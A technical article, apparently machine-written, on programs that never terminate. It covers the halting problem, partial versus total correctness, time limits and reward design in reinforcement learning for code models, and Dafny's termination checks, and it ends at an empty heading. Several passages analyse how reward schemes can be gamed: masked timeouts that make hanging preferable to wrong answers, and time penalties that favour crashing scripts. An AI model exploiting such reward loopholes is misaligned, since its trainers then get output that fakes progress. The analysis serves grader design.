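# Non-termination in rewards for generated programs, and termination checking in Dafny and Lean

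## Programs that may never stop, and two meanings of correct

Non-termination means that a program runs forever on some input. A small mistake in a loop can cause it. This old problem now also affects the training of language models that write code. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many candidate programs, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The grader is itself software, and it must score every program it receives, including those that never stop.

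There are two main ways to produce that training score. An execution-based reward comes from running the generated program on tests. A verifier reward is given when a program verifier or proof checker accepts the generated code. A verifier checks a mathematical proof that, on every permitted input, the code meets its specification, the formal statement of what a program may assume and must deliver. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, both work this way. Proof is attractive because tests cover only the inputs someone thought of, and a program can still fail on one that was overlooked, as Gauci observes in *Dafny* (2018). Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) also regard testing as only partial assurance in *WybeCoder*, which presents a system in which language models write programs together with their proofs.

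### Why waiting does not settle the matter

Suppose a grader starts a program and it is still running a minute later. If the program eventually halts, the grader can confirm this by waiting. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) describes the length of the computation as the witness that it halts. But waiting can never show that a program will run forever, because even a program that has run for a year might halt the next day.

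Reading a program's text instead of running it does not solve this problem in general. Suppose a procedure H could always report correctly whether any given program halts on any given input. Then we could write a program Q that takes the text of a program p and calls H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. Q loops forever if H answers yes and halts if H answers no. When Q runs on its own text, it halts if H answers that it doesn't and loops if H answers that it does, so H is wrong either way and cannot exist. Determining whether a given program halts on a given input is called the halting problem. It is undecidable, which means that no procedure answers it correctly in every case.

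This result is usually credited, somewhat loosely, to Alan Turing. His *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) proved that no general process determines whether a machine is "circle-free", meaning that it writes binary digits forever, or whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The word "halt" does not appear in the paper. Hamkins and Nenu trace the self-referential argument to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think a qualified attribution to Turing is reasonable, because printing and halting are almost the same problem. If every program were made to print a special symbol just before it stops, anyone who could predict the printing could predict the halting.

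The theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly decides whether any given program stops, but many individual programs are easy to decide. For example, a run that returns to exactly the same state as before will repeat forever, and an observer who records the states will notice. The hard cases are runs that go on forever without repeating a state. Hamkins and Nenu illustrate them with a program that searches for larger and larger pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by two). If there are only finitely many such pairs, the program will eventually start a search that never succeeds, working through ever larger numbers. Mathematicians do not know whether there are infinitely many pairs.

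*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) evaluates frontier models on the termination tasks of the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification. The models often predicted correctly whether a program terminates, but they frequently failed to describe an infinite run in a form that a verifier would accept. A reward based only on such predictions would be risky, because training favours whatever scores well, including any endless program that the model wrongly predicts will terminate.

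It is easy to find out whether a program halts within a fixed time limit. *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* notes that running a program for a year shows whether it halts within a year. A grader does the same with a far shorter limit, stopping any run that reaches the limit and recording a timeout. The timeout shows that the program did not finish in time, but leaves open whether it would ever have finished and what score it should earn.

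### Correct if it finishes, and correct because it finishes

A verifier does not run the program, so it cannot use a time limit to handle non-termination. Its guarantee depends on which of two claims it proves.

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced a notation that verifiers still build on. Its modern form is {P} C {Q}, where C is a program, the precondition P is a condition on the variables before C runs, and the postcondition Q is a condition on them afterwards. P and Q together make up the specification. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) gives two readings of the notation. Under partial correctness, if a run of C starts in a state satisfying P and terminates, it ends in a state satisfying Q. Total correctness also requires every run that starts in a state satisfying P to terminate.

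Total correctness implies partial correctness, but not the reverse. A program that only loops forever is partially correct for every specification, because it has no finished run that could violate one. *Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse* (Brotherston, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference through counterexamples: a finite run that ends in the wrong state refutes a claim of either kind, but an infinite run refutes only a claim of total correctness.

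Hoare's original system proves partial correctness. His triple carries the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates". His first example divides x by y, both non-negative whole numbers, by repeated subtraction: set r to x and q to 0, then, while y ≤ r, subtract y from r and add 1 to q. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that when the program ends, x = r + y·q and r is less than y. But the program does not terminate when y = 0, as Apt and Olderog note. Each pass then leaves r unchanged and adds 1 to q. The proof is still sound because it only describes runs that end, and no run with y = 0 does. Since q keeps growing, the state never repeats, so watching for repeated states would not detect this loop.

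Loops are the hard part of such proofs, because one cannot in general know beforehand how many passes a loop will make. The standard device is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. Hoare's rule for loops puts what one has to prove above the line and what then follows below it (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

```
      {I ∧ B} C {I}
---------------------------
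{I} while B do C {I ∧ ¬B}
```

I is the invariant, B is the loop condition and C is the loop body. Suppose that whenever C starts with I and B true and finishes, I is true at the end. Then whenever the loop starts with I true and finishes, I is true and B is false at the end. For the division program, the invariant is x = r + y·q. The rule does not show that the loop finishes.

For total correctness the proof needs a termination measure as well: a quantity that falls at every loop pass and cannot fall forever. The idea is older than Hoare's rule. Apt and Olderog find it in a talk that Turing gave in 1949, where he suggested that the programmer name a quantity "asserted to decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops", and again in Robert Floyd's work of 1967. The simplest measures are natural numbers. A natural number that starts at 40 and falls at every pass allows 40 passes at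 most. Writing t for the measure and z for its value when a pass begins, the rule becomes:

```
{I ∧ B ∧ t = z} C {I ∧ t < z}
-----------------------------
  {I} while B do C {I ∧ ¬B}
```

The conclusion looks the same, but it now also means that the loop terminates. Brotherston and colleagues compare the two rules and show that the upper line of the older rule can be derived from the upper line of this one. If t might be negative, the proof must also show that t ≥ 0 whenever the invariant holds. In the division program, the measure is r. Trying to prove that r falls reveals the missing case, because r falls only if y > 0, so the precondition must include that condition.

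Versions of the total rule differ in how much work they require of the person writing the proof. Manna and Pnueli (1974), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended Hoare's method so that a single proof establishes both correctness and termination. Apt and Olderog consider this combination often inconvenient, and present a rule with a separate premise that t decreases. They also describe a 1979 version in which the counter must drop by exactly 1 at each pass. To use it, one must know exactly how many passes remain, which is more than a termination proof needs and is sometimes hard to work out. The rule above lets t decrease by any amount.

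In principle, requiring a measure does not exclude any correct program. For the small language that Brotherston and colleagues study, every true claim of total correctness can be proved with these rules, assuming an oracle that decides whether one condition logically entails another. No algorithm can decide this in general once the conditions involve ordinary arithmetic. Someone still has to find the invariant and the measure, and failing to find a measure is no evidence that the program runs forever.

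Language models now find some of these invariants and measures. In an example from Gloeckle and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a loop that adds up the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. The specification is a closed formula for the total, the invariant is the matching formula for the sum after i passes, and the measure is n − i.

### A binary search with one fault

Binary search is a slightly harder program that shows the full difference between the two kinds of correctness. It looks for a value in a sorted array by halving the range of candidates. This version takes an array a of length n, with elements a[0] to a[n−1] in ascending order, and a value key. It should return the first index whose element is at least key, or n if no such element exists.

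```
lo := 0
hi := n
while lo < hi:
    mid := (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:
        lo := mid
    else:
        hi := mid
return lo
```

The invariant is mainly that every element before position lo is less than the key and every element from position hi on is at least the key. It also includes the bounds 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n.

The invariant holds at the start because there is nothing before position 0 and nothing from position n on. Each pass through the loop preserves it. While lo < hi, rounding down gives lo ≤ mid < hi, so a[mid] exists and neither assignment can push lo past hi. Because the array is sorted, if a[mid] is below the key, so is everything before it, and the program can safely set lo to mid. If a[mid] is at least the key, so is everything after it, and the program can safely set hi to mid. When the loop ends, lo < hi is false and lo ≤ hi still holds, so lo =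 hi. Everything before lo is then below the key and everything from lo on is at least the key, so lo is the right answer. By Hoare's rule, the program is partially correct for every sorted array and every key.

It is also nearly useless. For example, given the array 3, 7, 7, 12, 20 and the key 10, the right answer is index 3.

| Pass | lo | hi | mid | a[mid] | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | lo becomes 2 |
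| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 12 | hi becomes 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | lo stays at 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | lo stays at 2 |

From the third pass on nothing changes. The right answer sits in hi, and the program never returns it.

The loop runs forever whenever the correct answer, r, is not 0. The variable lo starts at 0, which is below r, and the program only moves it to positions whose elements are below the key. All such positions come before r, so lo never reaches r. The invariant keeps hi at r or above, so lo < hi is always true. When r = 0, every element is at least the key, so lo never moves and hi is repeatedly halved until it reaches 0. With the key 2 in the array above, hi goes from 5 to 2 to 1 to 0, and the program correctly returns 0. The program therefore halts exactly when the answer is 0, and it would pass a test suite containing only such cases.

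The natural candidate for a termination measure is hi − lo, the number of positions left to search. It decreases on every pass while it is 2 or more. When hi − lo is 1, rounding down makes mid equal to lo, so the assignment lo := mid leaves the difference at 1. The premise t < z therefore fails at the step where the program gets stuck.

The repair is to write lo := mid + 1. This preserves the invariant, because a[mid] is below the key and so belongs among the elements before lo, and because mid < hi means that mid + 1 does not exceed hi. The gap now shrinks on both branches, since either lo increases by at least one or hi moves to mid, which is strictly below the old hi. So hi − lo is a termination measure, and the repaired search is totally correct. By itself, the measure gives only a crude bound on running time, at most a million passes for an array of a million elements. The gap in fact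 at least halves on each pass, so 20 passes are enough.

The designer of a reward or a verifier can handle programs that may never stop in three ways. The first is to impose a time limit, under which the faulty search times out on any test whose answer is not 0. The second is to require a proof of termination. Dafny users supply one with a decreases clause that names the measure, and Lean users do so with restricted forms of recursion or with fuel, a counter that drops at each recursive call. The faulty search fails this requirement because no measure exists for it. The third is to prove correctness only for runs that finish, and the faulty search passes by that standard. In 1969 Hoare leaned towards a mixture. He thought that, apart from proofs that a program avoids infinite loops, it was probably better to prove the conditional claim and rely on the machine to give a warning when it had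 abandoned a run at some limit.

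## Scoring generated programs by running them under a time limit

Running a program under a time limit shows whether it stops within, say, ten seconds, even though no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. For most purposes, this is also the more useful thing to know. A search routine that takes a week to return the right index is as useless to the person who asked for it as one that loops forever, and a time limit rejects both. Requiring a proof of termination would not rule out the slow routine, since a program that provably stops can still take a thousand years. Time limits also work for any programming language, need no annotations or proofs, and let developers reuse the tests that already come with programming problems.

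### From program to reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a minimal grader, written for teaching. It saves the generated program and its tests in a temporary directory, starts a separate process that runs the tests, and waits for up to three seconds. The reward is 1 if the process ends in time and every test passes, and 0 if any test fails. If the three seconds run out, the grader kills the process and gives a reward of 0. The limit covers the whole test run, so a program that hangs on one test loses credit for all of them.

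According to a comment in the code, real training needs a hardened sandbox, meaning an isolated environment in which a program cannot damage the machine, fill its memory or reach the network. *Code-R1*, an open project for training code models, found Docker containers generally reliable but too slow, at about 20 programs a second on 192 processor cores. It recommends firejail, a lighter sandbox. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses firejail, and scores 16 programs for each of 64 problems in every training step. At the container speed, those 1,024 programs would take about 51 seconds.

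Other developers accept the overhead of containers and spread the work over many machines. For *NousCoder-14B*, Nous Research used a separate cloud container for every rollout. Each program runs on all the tests for its problem, hundreds on average, with a limit of 15 seconds and 4 GB of memory. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, run the tests on a dedicated cluster and record a status and a duration for each one. If the tests ran on the training machines, they would compete with the model for processor time, making the measured durations unreliable.

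Programs that never terminate take the most compute to score. Suppose the faulty binary search faces ten tests, two of which have the answer 0. It passes those two and loops on the other eight. If the tests run in sequence with a limit of 10 seconds each, the grader waits 80 seconds. If the reward requires every test to pass, the grader can stop at the first timeout, after 10 seconds, because the program has already failed. If the reward counts the tests passed, the grader has to run them all. Running them in parallel cuts the wait to about 10 seconds, but the eight loops still occupy eight cores. If all 16 rollouts for the problem contain the same fault, they use more than 21 minutes of processor time.

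### How long to wait

Many projects use one fixed limit. It is 10 seconds in *Code-A1* (2026), which trains a model that writes code alongside a model that writes tests, and the stated purpose is to prevent bottlenecks in training. But a fixed limit takes no account of how much work a problem requires. Li and colleagues therefore set the limit for each problem from the running time of a reference solution, which is known to be correct:

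```
limit = clamp(3 × reference runtime, 10 s, 30 s)
```

The clamp raises anything below 10 seconds to 10 and cuts anything above 30 seconds to 30.

| Reference runtime | Three times that | Limit | Limit ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 10 s | 50 |
| 6 s | 18 s | 18 s | 3 |
| 20 s | 60 s | 30 s | 1.5 |

Problems without a reference solution get a limit of 10 seconds. The rule follows the practice of programming contests. Li and colleagues want to avoid rejecting programs that are correct but slow, without waiting too long for ones that are unlikely to finish. The limit is three times the reference's running time only if the reference takes between 3⅓ and 10 seconds. Programs get more than three times the running time of a faster reference and less than three times that of a slower one, and a reference that needed more than 30 seconds would fail its own test.

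A generous time limit catches endless loops but probably does little to encourage speed. In the contest problems that Chambon and colleagues started from, the original tests take 0.088 seconds on average, so a solution ten times slower than usual would still pass a 10-second limit. To reward speed, they generated tests with much larger inputs and tried tighter limits, some of them taken from the running times of human solutions to the same test. They warn that badly tuned limits can remove the learning signal entirely, because if no program meets the limit, they all get the same score. They also tried letting programs keep running and ranking their times against those of human programmers. With the strongest of their setups, 30.9% of single attempts by a 32-billion-parameter model were both correct and among the fastest 30% of human solutions, compared with 13.7% after ordinary training on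 correctness.

### What a timeout earns

Long before language models wrote programs, a common safeguard in genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, was to cap the number of steps or loop passes a candidate could execute. Unlike a time limit, a step limit gives the same result on every machine. CodeRL (2022) was an early example of training language models on test results. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeRL combined graded penalties with a learned critic, a second model that estimates how good an attempt is. Many newer projects drop the critic and compare several attempts at the same problem, so the score given to a timeout also affects how training treats the other attempts.

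The best-known of these methods is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of programs for one problem, and each program i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)
```

where μ is the mean reward of the group, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely. If all rewards in the group are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The division by σ never changes the sign of an advantage, so the examples below leave it out.

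The simplest policy is to score a timeout the same as a wrong answer. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that the developers of DeepCoder, another code model, gave a reward only when a program passed all the sampled tests within the time limit. Nous Research gives 1 for passing every test and −1 for a wrong answer, a timeout or excessive memory use. Under GRPO, using −1 instead of 0 makes practically no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. Scoring timeouts differently from wrong answers would make a difference.

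In *A Reinforcement Learning Environment for Automatic Code Optimization in the MLIR Compiler* (2024), Bendib, Aouadj and Baghdadi trained an agent to speed up existing code by choosing transformations such as reordering its loops. They stop a run at ten times the original running time and return a fixed penalty. The penalty suits their reward, the logarithm of the speedup, because code that runs ten times slower already scores well below zero.

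A special penalty for timeouts works less well when programs are otherwise scored only as right or wrong. In a group with one right answer (reward 1), two wrong answers (0 each) and a timeout scored at −1, the mean reward is 0, so the wrong answers have an advantage of 0 and training does not discourage them. If the timeout scores −2, the mean falls to −1/4 and the wrong answers get an advantage of +1/4. Training then makes them more likely because another program in the group did worse.

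Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead charge every program for the time it uses. Their model writes scripts that train machine-learning models, so running times vary a great deal. A script with performance score r and running time δ earns

```
r − ρ·δ
```

where ρ is an estimate of the score per second that the model could earn by acting on its best options so far. For illustration, let ρ be 0.01 per second. A script that scores 0.8 in 50 seconds then earns 0.3, while one that needs 100 seconds for the same score earns −0.2.

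Tian and Yang noticed that this formula can favor scripts that crash. A script that crashes on its first line scores 0 and uses almost no time, so its reward is about 0, which is higher than the reward for the genuine attempt that took 100 seconds. They fix this by counting every failed script as having used the full time limit and subtracting a further 10. With a limit of 300 seconds in the example, a failed script gets −13 no matter how early it fails.

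On 22 machine-learning tasks, this method did 19.2% better on average than ordinary reinforcement learning with a time limit but no penalty for running time. Both methods had the same total time, and the average leaves out the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. On a task that asks for the author of a text, the ordinary model's script ran for 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727, while the script from the model trained with the penalty ran for 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469. The penalty seems to teach a model something that a time limit alone doesn't, at least where every second of running time matters.

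### Credit for the tests already passed

On the ten tests above, the faulty binary search earns 0 if the reward is all-or-nothing and 0.2 if the reward is the pass rate, the share of tests passed. The argument for the pass rate is that an all-or-nothing reward gives no training signal on hard problems, where every program in the group fails at least one test and so earns 0. Some developers use both. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program in the language Q runs on up to five tests with a limit of 10 seconds. Its reward is the pass rate, plus 2 if it passes every test, so a program that passes all five tests earns 3 and one that passes four of the five earns 0.8.

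Li and colleagues compared the pass-rate and all-or-nothing rewards under otherwise identical conditions. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on programming problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by GRPO improved faster at first with the pass rate, but the final results on single attempts were almost the same. With the pass rate, 40.9% of single attempts passed every test, compared with 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. When the model had 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 57.6% of problems with the all-or-nothing reward and 55.6% with the pass rate. Qwen3-4B did better with the all-or-nothing reward even on single attempts, by 46.4% to 44.2%.

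To find out why the extra feedback helped so little, they examined 392 problems on which no program in the group had passed every test. For each problem, they obtained a correct solution from a stronger model and measured whether a small training step on the pass-rate rewards made that solution more likely. The step barely raised its likelihood, because some programs in a group pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away, largely cancelling the effect.

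In one example, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the numbers into a single enormous integer and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before it timed out. Another program took a more useful approach but contained a logical error, so it passed fewer tests and received a lower advantage. Training therefore favoured the first program, even though its method would have to be abandoned.

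Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that needed only a small repair and those that were on the wrong track, including programs that were too slow by design. In 225 of the 392 problems, or 57%, rewarding programs by pass rate encouraged at least one on the wrong track and discouraged at least one that needed only a small repair. With GPT-5.4 as the judge instead, the share was much lower but still substantial, between 21.5% and 26.6% depending on the instructions.

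The faulty binary search scores 0.2, although adding "+ 1" would correct it, while the grid program scores 0.84 and needs a different method. The pass rate measures how many tests happen to avoid a fault, so it is a poor indicator of how hard the fault is to repair.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond Binary* that the plain pass rate can do worse than an all-or-nothing reward, and they attribute this to the number of easy tests. For 53% of the problems in one training collection, more than nine tenths of the tests were easy, meaning that the model's programs already passed each of them over 80% of the time. A program can then beat the group average by passing a few more easy tests, without any progress on the hard ones. Their remedy gives less weight to tests that are similar in difficulty to many others, gives more weight to tests that programs rarely pass, and adds a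 separate reward for passing everything. This form of partial credit raised the success rate of single attempts by up to 8.83 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

Staged rewards give credit before a program has passed any test. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) awards 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for executing without a runtime error, 0.6 for printing any output, and 0.6 + 0.4·k/T for passing k of T tests. A program that loops forever on every test has valid syntax, so it earns at least 0.2. A grader that checks only for runtime errors would give it 0.4, even though it never finishes executing. If the program prints a number before it starts looping, and the grader reads the output of the killed process, the program gets 0.6, the same as one that finishes and prints the wrong answer.

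Sijwali and Saha do not say which of these scores a timed-out program receives, though timeouts made up about 8% of the failures they counted. If passed tests still count when another test times out, the faulty binary search scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 2/10 = 0.68. The full reward in *SecureCodeRL* is 60% this score and 40% a security score, so a clean security scan would give the search a full reward of 0.808 out of 1. A grader could mostly avoid this by giving the credit for running and printing only to programs that exit by themselves. It is still unclear whether staged rewards help at all, because the evaluation used only 20 prompts per model and the best model passed at least one test on just one of them.

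### Leaving timeouts out of the update

Some developers mask the rollout when a timeout occurs, so its text contributes nothing to the training update. This is sensible because a run that hits a limit may have been going well, and a penalty would penalize the model for a budget that someone else chose.

Masking nevertheless gives the model a reason to prefer hanging to answering wrongly. This is a derivation from the advantage formula, not an experimental finding. Take a group of four programs, one right, two wrong and one timed out, and compare the advantages before scaling:

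| Treatment of the timeout | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0, like a wrong answer | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Masked, but its 0 still counts in the group mean | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Removed from the group entirely | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

With the timeout removed, the remaining rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1/3, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1/3. The hanging program has no effect on the update, as if its advantage were 0. The update therefore penalizes wrong answers but not hanging. This is still true if the timeout's reward of 0 is included in the mean, as long as the hanging program is left out of the update.

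A program that hangs gets an advantage of 0, so training never rewards it directly, and hanging becomes more common only because the alternatives become less common. Suppose a partly written program has probability q of ending in a right answer, and let b be the group's mean reward. Finishing the program then has an expected advantage of roughly q − b. Whenever q is below b, training makes finishing less likely, and some of the lost probability can go to hanging. If b is 1/3, for example, hanging has a higher expected advantage than finishing whenever q is below 1/3. This incentive disappears on problems that no program in the group solves, because all the advantages are then 0.

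Removing programs that time out from the group in effect trains the model to maximize the share of correct programs among those that finish. This resembles partial correctness, under which a run that never ends is not an error.

Several recent projects mask timeouts, mostly for agents, which work on a task over many steps and run commands along the way. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained a software-engineering agent purely by reinforcement learning, and the documentation of its training framework, rLLM's *DeepSWE*, lists masking for runs that time out or grow too long. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), where an agent has up to 45 minutes per task, runs that exhaust their budget are masked, but their rewards still count in the group mean. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) applies the same rule to research agents that exceed their limit on text or steps, to stop cut-off runs from destabilising training.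 An agent can hit such a limit because it works slowly or because a program it started never returns. The derivation depends only on the masking, so it covers both cases.

*SWE-Master* (2026), which also trains software-engineering agents, comes closest to testing masking. When it adopted DeepSWE's approach, with a reward of 0 and masking for runs that were cut off, the average reward fell steadily and training eventually collapsed. Its own reward design gave stable growth in a comparison run. Agents learning to keep running until they were cut off could explain the decline, but the experiment does not show that this happened. *SWE-Master* instead attributes the result to differences in the starting model and the difficulty of the data. Its agent had already learned from many long examples before reinforcement learning began, while DeepSWE's had not. A more direct check would track how often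 runs reach the limit under masking, and whether that share grows fastest on problems the model usually gets wrong.

Developers can keep most of the benefit of masking by reserving it for failures the program did not cause. The grader for *iCoder-27B* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a model for chip design and graphics-processor code, retries a run only after certain listed infrastructure errors. Other execution failures count against the program, and a sample leaves the group only when the grader cannot judge it. An endless loop in the generated code would then count as an ordinary failure, provided the list does not include timeouts.

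*Code-A1* has a stricter rule. Its grader retries a failed execution up to five times, waiting a minute between attempts, and gives a reward of 0 to any sample that still does not respond. The paper's reason is that all samples in the group then share the same reward, so the advantage is 0 and a sandbox failure cannot distort training. This holds when the whole group fails, but if one program in a group of four succeeds and the other three earn 0, an unresponsive program has an advantage of −1/4, just like a wrong answer. This unfairly penalizes a good program whose sandbox broke, but it gives the model no incentive to write programs that hang.

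## How Dafny demands evidence of termination

Dafny rejects a program before it runs unless it can prove that every loop and every chain of recursive calls ends on every permitted input, whereas a time limit only checks individual runs. According to *Termination*, a page of Dafny's official tutorial, this requirement applies to all programs by default, with one exception that programmers have to declare. Like a time limit, the requirement guards against programs that run forever. People who build verifiers also want it because a verifier could otherwise prove false statements.

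### Why the logic needs it

In most programming languages, a function f with f(x) = f(x) + 1 does limited harm, because a call to it only runs until the program crashes or someone kills it. In Dafny it would do more harm, because a Dafny function is a mathematical function, with a value for every permitted argument, and the verifier may use its definition as an equation in any proof. Subtracting f(x) from both sides of this equation gives 0 = 1. Everything follows from a false statement, so a proof that mentions f could then show that any program meets any specification, even if the program never runs f.

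Leino, who designed Dafny, explains in *Well-founded Functions and Extreme Predicates in Dafny* (2016) that an equation defining a function in terms of itself may have many solutions or none. For example, no function satisfies f(x) = f(x) + 1, while every function satisfies g(x) = g(x). The standard safeguard is to require that each recursive call has a smaller argument than the call that made it, according to a well-founded order, in which no sequence can decrease forever. The equation then has exactly one solution.

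The check may use the conditions under which a call happens. The Fibonacci function returns n if n < 2 and fib(n−2) + fib(n−1) otherwise, so the condition to prove is

```
2 ≤ n  ⟹  n − 2 < n  and  n − 1 < n
```

This is true for every natural number n. The corresponding condition for f is x < x, which is never true.

The same danger arises in proofs. A lemma in Dafny is a method that states a claim as its postcondition and proves it in its body. It is ghost code, which exists only for the verifier and which the compiler removes. Anyone who calls the lemma may use its claim from that point on, and a lemma may also call itself. This is how Dafny expresses proof by induction. For example, Leino proves that fib(n) is even exactly when n is a multiple of 3 with a lemma that calls itself for n − 2 and n − 1. Now consider this lemma (`ensures` marks the postcondition):

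```
lemma Anything()
  ensures 0 == 1
{
  Anything();
}
```

The body calls the lemma and obtains 0 = 1 from the call, which is the claim to be proved. This argument is circular, and it would work for any other claim after `ensures`. The only rule it breaks is that the call must terminate.

Non-termination does not always lead to a contradiction, however. Leino notes, crediting Manolios and Moore, that a function's defining equation always has a solution if the result type contains at least one value and every recursive call is a tail call, meaning that the function returns the result of the call unchanged. The faulty binary search would be such a function if we wrote it recursively. With lo = 2 and hi = 3, it would call itself with the same arguments, and the equation search(2, 3) = search(2, 3) is compatible with any answer. The proof assistants ACL2 and HOL can leave a function underspecified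 in this way. Dafny's requirement is therefore stricter than consistency requires, and the extra strictness catches the fault in the binary search.

### From a decreases clause to a question for the solver

Here is the faulty search in Dafny. The `requires` line is the precondition, that the array is sorted, and `==>` means "implies".

```
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
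  ensures 0 <= r <= a.Length
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < r ==> a[i] < key
  ensures forall i :: r <= i < a.Length ==> key <= a[i]
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < key
    invariant forall i :: hi <= i < a.Length ==> key <= a[i]
    decreases hi - lo
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key { lo := mid; } else { hi := mid; }
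  }
  return lo;
}
```

The decreases clause names the termination measure, hi − lo. For a loop, Dafny compares the measure's value X at the start of a pass, just after the loop test, with its value x at the end of the pass. For a recursive call, it compares the caller's measure with the call's. In the current Dafny reference manual, the condition for integers is `x < X && 0 <= X`, where `&&` means "and".

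The lower bound applies to the old value, so the new one may be negative. The Dafny tutorial illustrates this with a loop that starts at i = 0 and adds 5 to i while i < 11. The measure 11 − i takes the values 11, 6, 1 and −4. Dafny accepts the step from 1 to −4 because the pass began at 1, and no further pass begins at −4.

Integers are the usual choice, but Dafny has a built-in order for every type. Some of them are:

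| Type of measure | The new value x is smaller than the old value X if |
|---|---|
| Integer | x < X and 0 ≤ X |
| Real number | x ≤ X − 1.0 and 0.0 ≤ X |
| Boolean | x is false and X is true |
| Set | x is a proper subset of X |
| Inductive datatype, such as a finite list or tree | x is a part of the structure of X |
| Coinductive datatype, such as an endless stream | never |

Real numbers have to fall by at least 1 because otherwise a measure could go from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on without end. The last row rules out endless streams as evidence of termination, because removing the first element leaves another endless stream.

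To check the condition, Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie. As Gauci describes, the Boogie tool turns this into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. For the branch of the faulty search that moves lo, the termination part amounts to this:

```
     0 ≤ lo < hi ≤ n,  mid = (lo + hi)/2 rounded down,  a[mid] < key
⟹   hi − mid < hi − lo  and  0 ≤ hi − lo
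```

Z3 must prove, without running the search, that the formula holds for every array, key, lo and hi that satisfy the invariant and the loop test. A single exception makes the proof fail, and the state lo = 2 and hi = 3, in which the search got stuck earlier, is one. The measure is 1 before and after the pass, and 1 < 1 is false, so Dafny reports that the measure might not decrease.

With `lo := mid + 1`, Dafny must now prove hi − mid − 1 < hi − lo, which always holds because mid is at least lo. The branch that moves hi already passed the termination check, so Dafny accepts the program.

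The Viper Project's tutorial for Gobra, a verifier for Go, works through almost the same mistake. Unlike Dafny, Gobra checks only partial correctness until the programmer adds a `decreases` annotation to the function, so it accepts the search with `low = mid`. With the annotation, it reports that the function might not terminate, and it keeps reporting this after the programmer corrects `low = mid`, until the loop also has a measure. That measure must decrease on every pass. Each pass moves only one end of the search range, so neither `high` nor `N - low`, where `N` is the length of the array, is enough, and the measure must involve both `low` and `high`.

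Dafny can reject a loop that always terminates. Suppose n is a natural number, and a loop starts with i = 0, adds 1 to i while i ≠ n, and has the measure n − i. This loop terminates, but if its invariant doesn't include i ≤ n, the formula also covers states in which i is greater than n. The program never reaches those states, but Z3 can't exclude them, and in them the measure is negative at the start of a pass. Adding the invariant i ≤ n fixes the proof without changing the code that runs.

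Such a rejection also gives a language model more information than a timeout does, because Dafny points to the loop or call at fault. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this information to let a model revise its Dafny code up to 20 times. After each failed attempt, the model receives the verifier's messages, including any failed termination checks and their locations in the file.

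### When the programmer names no measure

If a loop has no `decreases` clause, Dafny guesses a measure. For a loop test of the form A < B, it guesses B − A. The faulty search would therefore still fail verification without the line `decreases hi - lo`, because Dafny would guess the same measure. The Dafny reference manual mentions binary search as a case where this guess works even though both A and B change.

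For a recursive function or method, Dafny's default decreases clause is usually the list of parameters in order. A factorial function that calls itself with n − 1 therefore needs no annotation. Because Dafny's defaults are so often right, many users never write a decreases clause, and a generated program without one may still be fully proved to terminate.

A for loop from one number to another needs no measure, because Dafny computes the two bounds once, before the loop starts, and the body may not assign to the counter. A while loop can run forever, as an example in the Dafny reference manual shows. The loop counts from 0 to 100 and is meant to skip the number 17. It does this with `continue`, which jumps to the end of the current pass. The jump also skips the line that adds 1 to the counter, so the loop stays at 17 forever, and the verifier reports that it may not terminate.

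### Measures with more than one part

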